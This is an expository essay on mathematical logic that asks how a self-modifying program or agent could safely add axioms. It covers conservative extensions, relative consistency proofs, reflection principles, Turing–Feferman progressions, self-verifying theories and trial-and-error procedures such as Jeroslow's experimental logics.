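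*On the arithmetical conservativity of ZFC + GCH over ZF* (Enayat 2015) calls this a routine consequence by modern standards. It also holds for GCH, which extends CH to all infinite sizes. The proof for ¬CH uses Cohen's method of forcing, which adds real numbers to a universe of sets but no natural numbers. *theory-edge mailing list, tautologies* (Davis 2001) explains that the result holds because sentences of arithmetic keep their truth value from one such universe to another. *Absoluteness of Clay prize problems* (Koskensilta 2004) adds that CH also proves nothing new in some larger classes of statements, which can refer to real numbers as well.

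Suppose two copies of a program start with ZFC, and one adds CH while the other adds ¬CH. Merging their axioms would produce a contradiction, but they can safely exchange all their arithmetical theorems, including every theorem about which programs halt, because ZFC already proves them all. If the copies instead start with PA, and one adds Con(PA) while the other adds ¬Con(PA), they can't safely exchange all their arithmetical theorems, because those theorems contradict each other.

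However, "This program computes the constant c to within 1%" is a statement of arithmetic only if arithmetic can define c. In *extramathematical notions and the CH*, Koskensilta points out that if the definition of c involves sets of real numbers, proving the program correct might require CH. An agent that used the program's output would then rely on CH.

### What it means for an axiom to be true

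Philosophers disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis (CH) has a truth value. If the axioms of a consistent theory include those of Peano arithmetic, its Gödel sentence is true, but we have no similar way to determine whether CH is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication whether CH is true, false, or perhaps neither.

Realists think there is a single universe of sets, in which the continuum hypothesis (CH) is either true or false even if nobody ever finds out which. They have a simple argument that ZFC is sound. If its axioms are true of all sets, and the natural numbers are among the sets, then its arithmetical theorems must be true. Thomas Forster made this argument in reply to Weaver's doubts about ZFC. Weaver accepted the inference in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC (platonic)* (2009), but it helps only those who already believe in such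 a universe. For a realist, adding CH to ZFC risks a false belief about sets but no new false belief about arithmetic.

A pluralist thinks there are many universes of sets and none of them is the real one. CH holds in some and fails in others, so adding it is a choice about which universes to study, and that choice can't be mistaken. A pluralist about sets can still hold that ¬Con(PA) is simply false, even though T also has models. An agent waiting for a search to end needs it to end after an ordinary number of steps, and in the models of T it ends only after a number of steps larger than every ordinary number.

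However, it is hard to say exactly what "ordinary" means here. Yan Sheng relays the mathematician John Baez's question about what the standard natural numbers are. ZFC proves that they are unique, up to a change of names. But if ZFC is consistent, it has models that contain a "proof" that ZFC is inconsistent, and the objects that count as standard numbers in such a model include extra ones like X. No list of axioms that a program can check rules out these extra objects. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain arithmetical truth with axioms, but it doesn't make T more useful to the waiting agent, because T still gives no step at which the search will end.

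A formalist avoids these questions by treating mathematics as the derivation of sentences from axioms. On this view, CH needs no truth value, and a mathematician who proves a theorem reports only that the axioms lead to it. In *formalism*, a discussion on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Robert Black observed that such a report is always a Σ1 claim, however complicated the theorem, because it states that a proof exists and can be checked by producing one. He asked what a formalist would make of "PA is consistent", which is Π1. The formalist can report that ZF proves it and that PA + ¬Con(PA) refutes it, but is the sentence true? Frank (2000) replied that he makes only the reports and does not try to answer the question, though he would be very interested if someone found a contradiction in PA.

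This position is coherent as long as the formalist has each proof. But mathematicians often show that a proof exists without writing it out, by reasoning in a stronger theory. If that theory is T, the formalist would report proofs that do not exist, because T proves that PA proves every sentence. So even a formalist who cares only about which sentences have proofs needs the stronger theory's Σ1 theorems to be true.

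Weaver raised the same problem with Fred Muller's philosophical defence of set theory. Muller treated the axioms of ZFC as an implicit definition of "set", and argued that they could be true because, after so much exploration, someone would have found any contradiction by now. Weaver objected that this supports only consistency, which doesn't guarantee that a program really halts when ZFC proves that it does. According to the logician Craig Smoryński, whom Weaver cites, Gödel had argued that a consistency proof would not achieve what formalists wanted, because a consistent theory of infinite sets might still prove false statements of arithmetic.

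## Extensions that come with a guarantee

A program can safely extend its axioms if someone has already proved that the extension does no harm. Every such proof assumes something about the program's existing theory, T. Adding definitions, or a few famous axioms such as the axiom of choice, requires only that T be consistent. Adding Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, or a stronger principle of the same kind requires more than consistency, but it also settles questions of arithmetic that T leaves undecided.

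### Definitions

A program that reasons about prime numbers in PA can add a new symbol, Prime(x), with an axiom that gives its meaning:

Prime(x) ↔ x > 1, and every divisor of x is 1 or x.

If we replace Prime(x) with the right-hand side throughout a proof, we get a proof in PA, because the new axiom becomes a sentence of the form B ↔ B, which is a logical truth. The extended theory therefore proves nothing new in the old language, which makes it a *conservative* extension. Since 0 = 1 belongs to the old language, a conservative extension of a consistent theory is consistent.

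Definitions of functions need more care. Suppose the program adds a symbol half(x) with the axiom half(x) + half(x) = x. Then half(1) would be a number whose double is 1, but PA proves that no such number exists, so the new theory is inconsistent. Before it defines a function, the program has to prove that exactly one suitable value exists for every x. It also has to use a fresh symbol each time. If c is new, adding either "c = 0" or "c = 1" gives a conservative extension, but adding both gives a contradiction.

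A conservative extension can even introduce new kinds of objects. The theory ACA₀ adds sets of numbers to PA, with axioms stating that the numbers satisfying any given arithmetical formula form a set. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, use a short argument to show that ACA₀ proves nothing new about numbers. If PA does not prove a sentence A, then PA has a model in which A is false. We can extend that model by taking as its "sets" all the collections of its numbers that a formula can define. The axioms of ACA₀ hold in the extended model, but A is still false because the numbers are the same as before, so ACA₀ does not prove A either.

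Conservative extensions can make proofs shorter and easier to find, but they don't prove any statement in the old theory's language that the old theory couldn't already prove.

### New inference rules in theorem provers

Users of theorem provers, which are programs that build or check formal proofs, often want to add new inference rules, such as a fast method for simplifying equations. Harrison's *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995) compares three ways to do this.

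The simplest way to extend a prover is to write the new rule into it. Harrison warns that rules that look "obviously sound" often turn out not to be, and one bad rule can make every later theorem worthless.

Robin Milner and his assistants found a safer way in the 1970s with a prover called Edinburgh LCF. Users can write any program as a new rule, but the program can create theorems only by calling a small set of primitive rules. HOL, a later prover of this type, has eight primitive rules. The programming language enforces the restriction by treating "theorem" as a type of data that only the primitive rules can produce. A badly written rule may fail to prove anything, but it cannot produce an invalid theorem, so nobody has to verify the rule.

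Users must still trust the primitive rules and the programming language. Anyone who doubts them can have the prover record every primitive step, then check the record with a separate program. Harrison quotes a 1991 procurement standard for safety-critical software, which estimated that such a checker might take only ten pages of code.

The third way is to prove, inside the prover, that the code for the new rule is correct, and then run the code directly without breaking its work into primitive steps. This is safe only if the prover's theory proves no false claims about which sentences have proofs. PA + ¬Con(PA) fails this condition because it proves that every sentence has a proof, so it would certify a rule that accepts every sentence.

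Harrison found little evidence for many researchers' belief that the LCF method was too slow for large proofs and that provers would need the third method. HOL's users spent most of their time working out how to prove something, not waiting for the computer. He also pointed out that nobody had answered Rob Arthan's question of whether there is a natural type of problem that a program can decide quickly, but for which it cannot quickly find proofs made of primitive steps.

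A self-modifying program built like LCF could rewrite its proof-search methods any number of times, even at random, and still prove only what its fixed axioms and primitive rules allow.

### Axioms that are consistent if the old ones are

The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each. Adding it to ZF is not a conservative extension, because ZF can state the axiom but, if consistent, cannot prove it. The extension still comes with a guarantee that if ZF is consistent, so is ZF with the axiom added. Gödel proved this using L, the collection of sets he also used for the continuum hypothesis.

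A formula defines each set in L using sets from earlier stages. All of L can therefore be arranged in a single order in which every non-empty set has a first member. A function can then choose the first member of each non-empty set in a collection, so the axiom of choice holds in L, and ZF proves this.

Now suppose that ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice, proves a contradiction. Go through the proof and change "for every set" to "for every set in L", and "there is a set" to "there is a set in L". Every axiom in the proof becomes a theorem of ZF, every step still follows from earlier ones, and the last line is still a contradiction. ZF is therefore inconsistent too. This conversion is so mechanical that a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that it works:

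Con(ZF) → Con(ZFC).

A proof of this kind is a *relative consistency* proof. It does not show that ZF is consistent or that the axiom of choice is true. In 1963, Paul Cohen gave one for the negation of the axiom, so a program that trusts ZF can safely add either the axiom or its negation, but not both.

In arithmetic, even a false axiom can have a relative consistency proof. PA proves

Con(PA) → Con(PA + ¬Con(PA)),

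which is the second incompleteness theorem for PA, carried out inside PA. A program that accepted any axiom with a relative consistency proof might therefore adopt the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

PA cannot prove that, if it is consistent, it stays consistent when the true statement Con(PA) is added. Suppose a theory T that contains PA proved Con(T) → Con(T + Con(T)). Then T + Con(T) would prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if adding Con(T) is safe, T cannot prove this from the assumption of its own consistency alone.

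### Consistency statements and reflection principles

An agent that trusts its theory T can express that trust in axioms of increasing strength. In these formulas, Prov refers to proofs in T:

- **Con(T):** ¬Prov(0 = 1)
- **Local reflection:** Prov(A) → A, for every arithmetical sentence A
- **Uniform reflection:** ∀x (Prov(A(x)) → A(x)), for every arithmetical formula A(x)

In the last line, Prov(A(x)) means that T proves the sentence we get by substituting the number x into the formula A. Both reflection principles are infinite lists of axioms. A single axiom stating that every theorem of T is true would need an extra symbol for truth, as *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) notes.

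Con(T) is equivalent to local reflection for the sentence 0 = 1. Uniform reflection implies local reflection, and Goodstein's theorem illustrates how much it adds. For each starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0. PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number, but it cannot prove the theorem itself, that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Adding uniform reflection makes the theorem provable. Let A(x) be "the sequence starting from x reaches 0". PA proves "for every x, Prov(A(x))", and uniform reflection then gives "for every x, A(x)".

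If T is sound, all these extensions of T are sound:

1. Every new axiom is true. If T does not prove A, then Prov(A) is false, which makes Prov(A) → A true. If T does prove A, then A is true because T is sound, and again Prov(A) → A is true. The same reasoning applies to A(x) for each value of x, and Con(T) is a special case.
2. Suppose the extended theory proves an arithmetical sentence B. The proof uses only finitely many of the new axioms, so T alone proves that if those axioms hold, then B.
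3. That theorem of T is arithmetical, so it is true. The new axioms are true as well, and therefore so is B.

If T is 1-consistent, meaning that it proves no false Σ1 sentence, then T + Con(T) is also 1-consistent. If T + Con(T) proved a false Σ1 sentence S, then T would prove "¬Con(T) or S". Both halves are false Σ1 sentences, so their disjunction is equivalent to a single false Σ1 sentence, which T would also prove, contradicting its 1-consistency. Consistency alone is not enough, since PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, but adding its own consistency statement produces a contradiction.

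### Adding consistency again and again

T + Con(T) does not prove its own consistency, but a program can add that too. Starting from PA, this gives a sequence:

T₀ = PA

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ)

Every theory in the sequence is sound and proves more than the one before. Let T_ω be their union. It is also sound, because any proof in it uses axioms from only finitely many stages. The program can go on to T_ω + Con(T_ω), which is stage ω + 1, and continue from there. Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) to find out how much of Gödel's incompleteness they could remove.

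To write Con(T_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic, we need a program that lists the axioms of T_ω. Many programs produce the same list, and each leads to a different sentence. Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that the recipe "add the consistency of the previous stage" therefore does not determine stage ω + 1.

Even for PA, what a consistency statement implies can depend heavily on which program lists the axioms. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A program D could list the axioms of PA while searching for a solution, and add 0 = 1 to the list if it finds one. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that no solution exists, so D lists exactly the axioms of PA. But PA can prove that if the theory D lists is consistent, Fermat's Last Theorem is true, because a solution would make that theory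 inconsistent. If we add the sentence "the theory that D lists is consistent" to PA, Fermat's Last Theorem therefore follows in a few lines.

Turing used a similar idea to prove a completeness theorem:

*For every true Π1 sentence S, one can describe the stages in such a way that stage ω + 1 proves S.*

In Turing's setting, each finite stage has only one description, so the first choice comes at stage ω, which needs a program that lists the stages before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives the proof, which uses a program e that has access to its own code. On input n, e checks whether S holds for every number from 0 to n. If it does, e outputs stage n. If it doesn't, e outputs the stage after the limit of its own list.

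1. Since S is true, e lists the ordinary stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and their limit is T_ω.
2. Suppose instead that S were false. Then the list would include the stage after its own limit, which has the limit theory's consistency as an axiom. But the limit theory contains every theory on the list, so it would prove its own consistency and be inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out step 2. It therefore proves that if the limit theory is consistent, S is true.
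4. The next stage, ω + 1, has the consistency of the limit theory as an axiom, so it proves S.

This proof depends entirely on how e describes the limit and uses none of the consistency statements from the infinitely many finite stages. Turing recognized this and wrote that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value". The completeness theorem shows that his method can prove Fermat's Last Theorem if that is true, but to trust the description, one would first have to assume Fermat's Last Theorem.

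### Reaching every truth of arithmetic

Turing also hoped to prove all true Π2 sentences by using local reflection instead of consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this is impossible, however far the sequence goes and however we describe it. Everything that repeated local reflection proves already follows from PA together with the true Π1 sentences. Each new axiom has the form Prov(A) → A. If the earlier stage does not prove A, then ¬Prov(A) is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies the axiom. If the earlier stage proves A, the axiom adds nothing. Goodstein's theorem is a true Π2 sentence that does not follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences, so repeated local reflection cannot prove it.

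Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that uniform reflection has no such limit. For every true sentence of arithmetic, some description of the stages leads to a theory that proves it. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), the proof uses uniform reflection to imitate an infinite rule of inference, the *ω-rule*:

from A(0), A(1), A(2), … infer ∀x A(x).

With the ω-rule, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof in the form of an infinite tree. For Goodstein's theorem, the tree has one branch for each starting number. Along each branch, we check steps 0, 1, 2 and so on until the sequence reaches 0. A branch would go on forever if its sequence never reached 0, but every branch ends because the theorem is true. As Pakhomov and colleagues recount, Kurt Schütte showed in 1956 that a program can generate such a tree for any true sentence.

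Uniform reflection lets us work through the tree from the ends of the branches to the root. If earlier theories prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, and the next theory can prove that they do, reflection gives ∀x A(x). The stages of the sequence follow the points of the tree, so they form a proper sequence only if every branch ends, that is, only if the sentence is true.

Feferman's own proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov and colleagues found a much shorter one, which relies on the fact that ACA₀ is a conservative extension of PA. It uses *well-orderings*, which are orderings with no infinite descending sequence. Given a true sentence A:

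1. Construct a program that computes an ordering L, such that ACA₀ proves "A is true if and only if L is a well-ordering".
2. ACA₀ plus the statement that L is a well-ordering proves nothing more about numbers than PA plus induction along L. So PA plus induction along L proves A.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along L, with one extra stage at the end, proves induction along L, and therefore A.

The same paper determines how many stages are necessary. The ordinal ω² is the length of ω sequences of length ω placed end to end, and ω³ is the length of ω sequences of length ω². If the stages can follow any ordering that a program computes and PA proves to be an ordering, ω + 1 stages are enough for every true Π3 sentence, ω² + 1 for every true Π5 sentence, and ωⁿ + 1 for every true Π2n+1 sentence. These bounds are sharp. For example, some true Π2 sentence cannot be proved in only ω stages. Feferman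 described the stages with a more restrictive system of notation, and his bound was ω to the power ω^(ω+1). Pakhomov and colleagues lower it to ω^ω, the limit of ω, ω², ω³ and so on, and show that no smaller bound works for every sentence.

### Why no program can choose the right descriptions

These results don't give a self-modifying program a safe way to learn every truth of arithmetic. With Turing's construction, a program can mechanically write down the description that matches any Π1 sentence S without knowing whether S is true. But if S is false, the description leads to an inconsistent theory, so the program has to know whether S is true before it can know whether the description is safe to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same circularity in Feferman's theorem, where recognising a correct description is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is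 true.

Turing proved that no general method recognises the correct descriptions. If one existed, a program could use it to list them all, join the sequences they describe into one long sequence, and add a stage at the end. This new sequence would be longer than any sequence described on the list. But its own description would be correct and so would also be on the list, which means the sequence would have to be longer than itself, and that is impossible.

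A program can avoid the problem by always describing its current theory using the list of axioms it actually has. This is safe if the original theory is sound. But because the program then follows a fixed rule, all its stages together form a single incomplete theory. Feferman also showed that some endless series of correct descriptions proves every truth of arithmetic, but Walsh explains that picking out such a series is even harder than picking out those truths directly.

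Turing concluded that mathematics needs both ingenuity in finding proofs and what he called intuition, meaning judgments that do not come from conscious reasoning. In his sequences, intuition is needed only to recognise that a description is correct, and the rest is mechanical. He wanted a logic to rely on intuition as little as possible, and to make clear where it does.

*Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) recounts that Turing also suggested a partial solution, which was to allow only carefully selected descriptions. Logicians have since used this idea to measure the strength of theories. Starting from the weak arithmetic theory EA⁺ and adding consistency in the usual way, it takes ε₀ stages to prove all the Π1 theorems of PA, where ε₀ is the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. For PA + Con(PA) it takes twice as many. These measurements depend on a "natural"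 description of the stages, and Walsh reports that nobody has a convincing definition of "natural". Without one, a program has no test to apply, although a person can usually tell a natural description from one like D.

A similar puzzle arises when people compare whole theories. In Walsh's sense, one theory is at least as strong as another if its consistency implies the other's. In general, some pairs of theories cannot be compared this way, and some sequences of theories get weaker forever. But the theories that mathematicians study can be ranked from weaker to stronger, and the strong set theories among them do not disagree about arithmetic. This gives some reason to trust the arithmetic on which those theories agree. It gives no such support to axioms that a program has combined arbitrarily, because the known exceptions to this pattern are all artificial theories.

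### A theory that asserts its own consistency

Instead of adding consistency statements forever, a program might try to cover all of them with a single axiom about itself:

*There is no proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of T together with this axiom.*

Stephen Kleene showed how to add to a theory T an arithmetic axiom expressing the consistency of the resulting theory, U. U proves Con(U) immediately, because Con(U) is one of its axioms. But if T contains PA, so does U, and a consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove its own consistency. U is therefore inconsistent, even if T is sound.

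Con(T) is safe to add to a sound T because it is only about T, whose consistency doesn't depend on what the program adds. Kleene's axiom asserts the consistency of a theory that includes the axiom itself, and adding it creates a contradiction.

Some weaker theories can consistently contain an axiom of this kind. Willard (2001) constructs several in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*. The second incompleteness theorem requires a theory to show that from one of its proofs we can construct other, longer ones. The codes of those longer proofs are much larger numbers, so the theory must prove that such numbers exist. PA can do this because it proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Willard's theories are built on operations such as subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than their inputs.

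These theories can still express "x times y is z" in terms of division, and they can prove a translated form of every Π1 theorem of PA, including that multiplication is commutative. But they cannot prove that every x and y have a product.

How much else these theories must do without depends on how they define a proof. A *semantic tableau* is a restricted type of proof that breaks down the negation of a theorem piece by piece until every case is contradictory. Unlike an ordinary proof, it cannot establish a lemma and then use it. Willard found theories that prove there is no tableau proof of 0 = 1 from their own axioms and can still prove that any two numbers have a sum. A theory that proves there is no ordinary proof of 0 = 1 from its own axioms cannot also prove that any two numbers have a sum. It cannot even prove that every number has a successor, by a result of Robert Solovay that applies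 to any consistent theory with enough of PA's Π1 theorems.

Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, proves that the tableau version is consistent if the axioms of its base theory, such as PA, are true. For each Π1 sentence S, the new theory has an axiom stating that if the base theory proves S, then S holds. It also has an axiom asserting its own consistency. Someone who doubts PA gains no reassurance when a theory built on PA proves itself consistent, because the argument that the theory is safe assumes that PA's axioms are true.

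Willard shows that even these theories cannot consistently prove "if this theory proves S, then S" for every Π1 sentence S. They can prove a limited version, in which S holds for all numbers up to x, provided that x is not too close to the largest number. No largest number exists, so every ordinary number meets this condition, but these theories cannot rule out a largest number because they cannot prove that every number has a successor. Suppose an agent with such a theory learns that the theory proves "this patch never erases the backups". From the limited version alone, the agent can conclude that the patch will not erase them within x steps, for any x it can show to be small enough, but not that the patch will never erase them.

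Willard calls the theories awkward and estimates that the usual forms of Gödel's second theorem settle at least 90% of Hilbert's question about proving arithmetic consistent. In practice, a program using the version that covers ordinary proofs could not prove that a counter can always go up by one.

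## Adding axioms on trial and withdrawing the bad ones

Each of these guarantees needs a proof in advance that the new axiom does no harm. Hartley Rogers's 1957 proposal, as Lucas reports it, needs no such proof. Rogers's machine would consider statements that nobody had proved or disproved and sometimes add one to its axioms provisionally. If the new axiom later led to a contradiction, the machine would drop it and add its negation instead. The examples of candidate axioms were Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, and Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

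Lucas objected that the machine might adopt the wrong one of two undecided sentences, such as the negation of its Gödel sentence, and never derive a contradiction. He also replied, as described earlier, that a machine that follows rules has a Gödel sentence. Finally, he said that a machine would be arbitrary and irrational if it kept its bad axioms and merely refused to state the contradictions that follow from them.

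How far these objections hold depends on how the machine works, so it helps to have a definite procedure.

### Keeping each sentence until it fails

Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a list of all the sentences of arithmetic. At stage s, a program looks at the first s sentences on this list and the first s proofs on a list of all proofs. It goes through the sentences in order and makes a choice for each one:

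- It chooses Aᵢ if none of the s proofs derives a contradiction from PA, the choices it has just made for the earlier sentences, and Aᵢ.
- Otherwise it chooses ¬Aᵢ.

At the next stage it has one more sentence and one more proof, and it makes all the choices again.

Suppose A₁ is the claim that some even number between 4 and a million is not the sum of two primes, and A₂ is Goldbach's conjecture. A₁ is false, but refuting it takes a long calculation. A much shorter proof shows that A₁ and A₂ contradict each other.

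| What the program has found so far | Choice for A₁ | Choice for A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | A₁ | A₂ |
| A₁ and A₂ contradict each other | A₁ | ¬A₂ |
| PA refutes A₁ | ¬A₁ | A₂ |

Goldbach's conjecture comes back at the end because only the false A₁ had counted against it.

Every choice eventually settles:

1. Suppose the choices for all the sentences before Aᵢ have settled. (For A₁ there are none to wait for.)
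2. If Aᵢ contradicts PA and those choices, the program eventually reaches a proof of the contradiction. It then chooses ¬Aᵢ at every later stage.
3. If there is no contradiction, the program never finds one, and it chooses Aᵢ at every later stage.

The set T of final choices is complete, because it contains either Aᵢ or ¬Aᵢ for every i. If PA is consistent, T is also consistent with PA. A sentence that the program keeps permanently does not contradict PA and the earlier choices. If the program permanently rejects a sentence, PA and the earlier choices already prove its negation, so adding the negation creates no contradiction. Any contradiction would use only finitely many choices, and no finite number of them produces one.

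The program can revise its choices for the first n sentences only a limited number of times. If we write 0 for each choice of Aᵢ and 1 for each choice of ¬Aᵢ, these choices form a binary number. In the example, the number goes from 00 to 01 to 10. Whenever choices change, the first one to change goes from 0 to 1, because the choices before it stay the same and the program never loses a proof it has found. The number can therefore only go up, so it changes at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. Ten sentences allow at most 1,023 changes, though there is no way to calculate how long they will take.

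Roberto Magari described a very similar process in the 1970s, which he called a dialectical system. Amidei, Andrews and colleagues prove in *Trial and Error Mathematics* that such a system always ends with a completion if it starts without a contradiction and uses the rules of classical logic.

### Why the procedure does not contradict Gödel

T is consistent and complete and contains Q, so by the first incompleteness theorem, no program can list exactly the sentences of T. The procedure prints every sentence of T at some stage, but it also prints sentences that it later withdraws. No program can tell which choices are final, because such a program could list T by printing each choice once it was final.

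Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied this kind of procedure in general. A program answers "yes" or "no" and may change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer is always right, but there is no general way to tell whether the latest answer is the last. For the halting problem, the program first answers "it never halts" and changes its answer at most once, if it sees the other program halt. Putnam proved that a question can be answered by trial and error exactly when both "yes" and "no" can be expressed in Σ2 form. These are also the questions a program could answer outright if it had a device that solves the halting problem.

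An agent can't wait for the final answers, so it has to act on its current axioms. These are inconsistent again and again:

1. Suppose that PA and the s choices made at stage s are consistent together. Then those choices are all final. A sentence that the program has kept fits with the choices before it, and a sentence that it has rejected already has a refutation.
2. If this were true at every stage after some stage t, a program with the number t written into it could run the procedure, ignore everything up to t, and list T.
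3. No program can list T, so the current axioms are inconsistent at infinitely many stages.

At such a stage, the agent's axioms imply that every patch is safe, even one that erases the agent's backups. If the agent finds a proof that this patch is safe and installs it, withdrawing the axiom later will not restore the backups.

The procedure is also consistent with Levin's result that a completion contains information about ρ that no calculation can create. For any n, the program's answers to n-bit questions are all final after some stage, and they then contain this information. But stopping the program at that stage requires knowing the stage's number, which already contains the information.

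### What the final theory gets wrong

Arithmetic can describe the procedure and therefore define T, so by Tarski's theorem T is not the set of true sentences. Since T is complete, it must contain a false one. Robert Jeroslow's theorem of 1975 shows that the error already occurs among the simplest undecided sentences:

*If a consistent theory contains PA and trial and error can decide which sentences are its theorems, then some true Π1 sentence is not a theorem.*

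Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, gives a proof based on a self-referential sentence. For T, a slightly shorter version works. Let D be a sentence for which

PA proves: D ↔ "the program chooses D at only finitely many stages".

Let t be a stage after which the choice for D never changes.

1. Suppose the final choice is D. Then "the program chooses D at every stage after t" is a true Π1 sentence. It implies ¬D, so T cannot contain it without being inconsistent.
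2. Suppose the final choice is ¬D. Then "the program chooses ¬D at every stage after t" is a true Π1 sentence. It implies D, so again T cannot contain it.

T is complete, so in both cases it contains the negation instead. The negation is a false Σ1 sentence stating that the choice for D will change again after stage t. T also contains the corresponding false sentence for every stage later than t, so it always implies that another change is coming.

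T is therefore consistent but not 1-consistent, so even an agent that had all the final choices at once could not rely on T's theorems about which programs halt.

This supports Lucas's objection about undecided sentences. If ¬Con(PA) is the first sentence on the list, the program keeps it forever, because PA never refutes it. If Con(PA) comes first, the program keeps that instead, so only the order of the list determines which one it keeps. Lucas compared a theory that adopts the wrong sentence to certain strange geometries, which are "not actually inconsistent, but rather wrong".

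However, the objection does not apply to Fermat's Last Theorem or Goldbach's conjecture. Both are Π1 sentences, so the machine would eventually refute and withdraw either one if it were false.

A program could therefore put only Π1 sentences on trial and withdraw each one if it finds a counterexample. Its final axioms would be PA and all the true Π1 sentences, and it would reverse its decision about each sentence at most once. The resulting theory is sound, but it still leaves Goodstein's theorem undecided.

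The drawback of this method is that the theorems don't settle, even though the axioms do. The program may go on forever deriving the same sentence from one false axiom after another, withdrawing each axiom in turn. By Jeroslow's theorem, no method of trial and error can settle which sentences follow from PA and the true Π1 sentences. A program can end up with all the true Π1 sentences or settle every question of arithmetic, but not both.

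Godziszewski shows that the same difficulty arises if the program adds only the Π1 sentences that PA leaves undecided. These are all true, and together with PA they imply all the other true Π1 sentences. He concludes that undecidable sentences are not "algorithmically learnable", and suggests that this is why people find them hard. That overstates the result, because a program can learn which Π1 sentences are undecided by assuming each one is undecided until it finds a proof or a refutation. Only the consequences of these sentences, taken together, are unlearnable.

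Pavlovic and Pavlovic describe a related danger in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs*. They construct belief systems that can explain any observed change by an update the current belief already anticipates, so no observation ever refutes them. They argue that bots and other automated learners are likely to converge on such theories. The construction shows that these beliefs are possible, but how often real learners reach them is an empirical question.

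### Gödel's theorem for theories that change

Jeroslow's *experimental logics* model reasoning by trial and error. At each moment, an experimental logic accepts certain finite objects, such as proofs from the current axioms, as justifications for certain sentences. A program can check whether the logic accepts a given object as a justification for a given sentence at a given moment. A sentence is *recurring* if the logic accepts it at infinitely many moments, and *stable* if the logic accepts it at every moment from some point on. The logic is *convergent* if every recurring sentence is stable.

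The keep-until-refuted procedure is convergent, but the program that tries out only Π1 sentences is not if we count everything it derives as accepted. According to *Experimental logics and Π30 theories* (1977), a logic is convergent exactly when trial and error can decide which sentences it accepts, so Jeroslow's theorem applies to every convergent logic.

More computing power would only move the limit to more complex sentences. *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Salehi and Seraji, 2015) recounts how Petr Hájek extended Jeroslow's theorem to higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. If the program had a device that solves the halting problem, its final theory could contain every true Π1 sentence, but if its theorems settled, it would still miss a true Π2 sentence.

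Rosser's form of Gödel's theorem, which assumes only consistency, fails for theories that a program reaches in the limit, since T is a counterexample. Salehi and Seraji point out that two published papers claimed to extend Rosser's theorem to theories that no program can list, and that both proofs were wrong. A version of Gödel's theorem does hold under stronger assumptions. Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, considers programs that can assert sentences and also retract them. The program's final axioms are the sentences that it asserts at some point and never retracts afterwards. For example, a program can assert that each polynomial equation has no whole-number solution, and retract the assertion if it finds a solution to that equation. The sentences that remain are all true, but no program can list them.

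Let F be a set of final axioms that proves everything PA does. From the program's code, Savelyev constructs a sentence α with these properties:

- If F is 1-consistent, F does not prove α.
- If F is *2-consistent*, F does not refute α. (This is ω-consistency restricted to claims that some number has a given Π1 property.)
- PA proves that if F is 1-consistent, then α is true. A 1-consistent F therefore cannot prove its own 1-consistency.

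So Lucas was wrong that Gödel's argument applies unchanged to Rogers's machine. If the machine's final theory is merely consistent, it may be complete. But if it is sound, it meets all of Savelyev's conditions and is therefore incomplete.

A final theory can prove its own consistency. PA proves that T is consistent if PA is. If Con(PA) comes first on the list, the program keeps it, so T contains Con(PA) and proves that T is consistent. This does not contradict the second incompleteness theorem, which is about theories that a program can list. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså 2017) examines what such results mean for the debate about minds and machines. These results offer an agent little reassurance, since T is not even 1-consistent.

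An earlier paper, *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (Savelyev, 2020), applies the idea to humanity as a whole. Mathematicians assert sentences and sometimes retract them, and a majority consensus could determine what humanity asserts at any time. If a program could imitate this process and the assertions that last are sound, there is a true sentence of arithmetic that humanity will never settle. Savelyev finds it implausible that the lasting assertions are unsound, because human knowledge seems to converge on truth. But people could accept a consistent false axiom forever, just as the keep-until-refuted procedure does, unless they have some way other than refutation to recognise that it is false.

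### Contradictions that experts found

Experts have also adopted axioms that turned out to be inconsistent, and these cases give some idea of how trial and error works in practice.

| Axiom or system | Proposed | Contradiction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's Basic Law V | 1893 | Russell, 1902 | 9 years |
| Church's first logic, revised version | 1933 | Kleene and Rosser, 1935 | 2 years |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic* | 1940 | Rosser, 1942 | 2 years |
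| Reinhardt cardinals, with the axiom of choice | 1967 | Kunen, 1971 | 4 years |

Frege's Basic Law V states that two properties determine the same collection exactly when they apply to the same things. It implies that every property determines a collection. Russell considered the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not.

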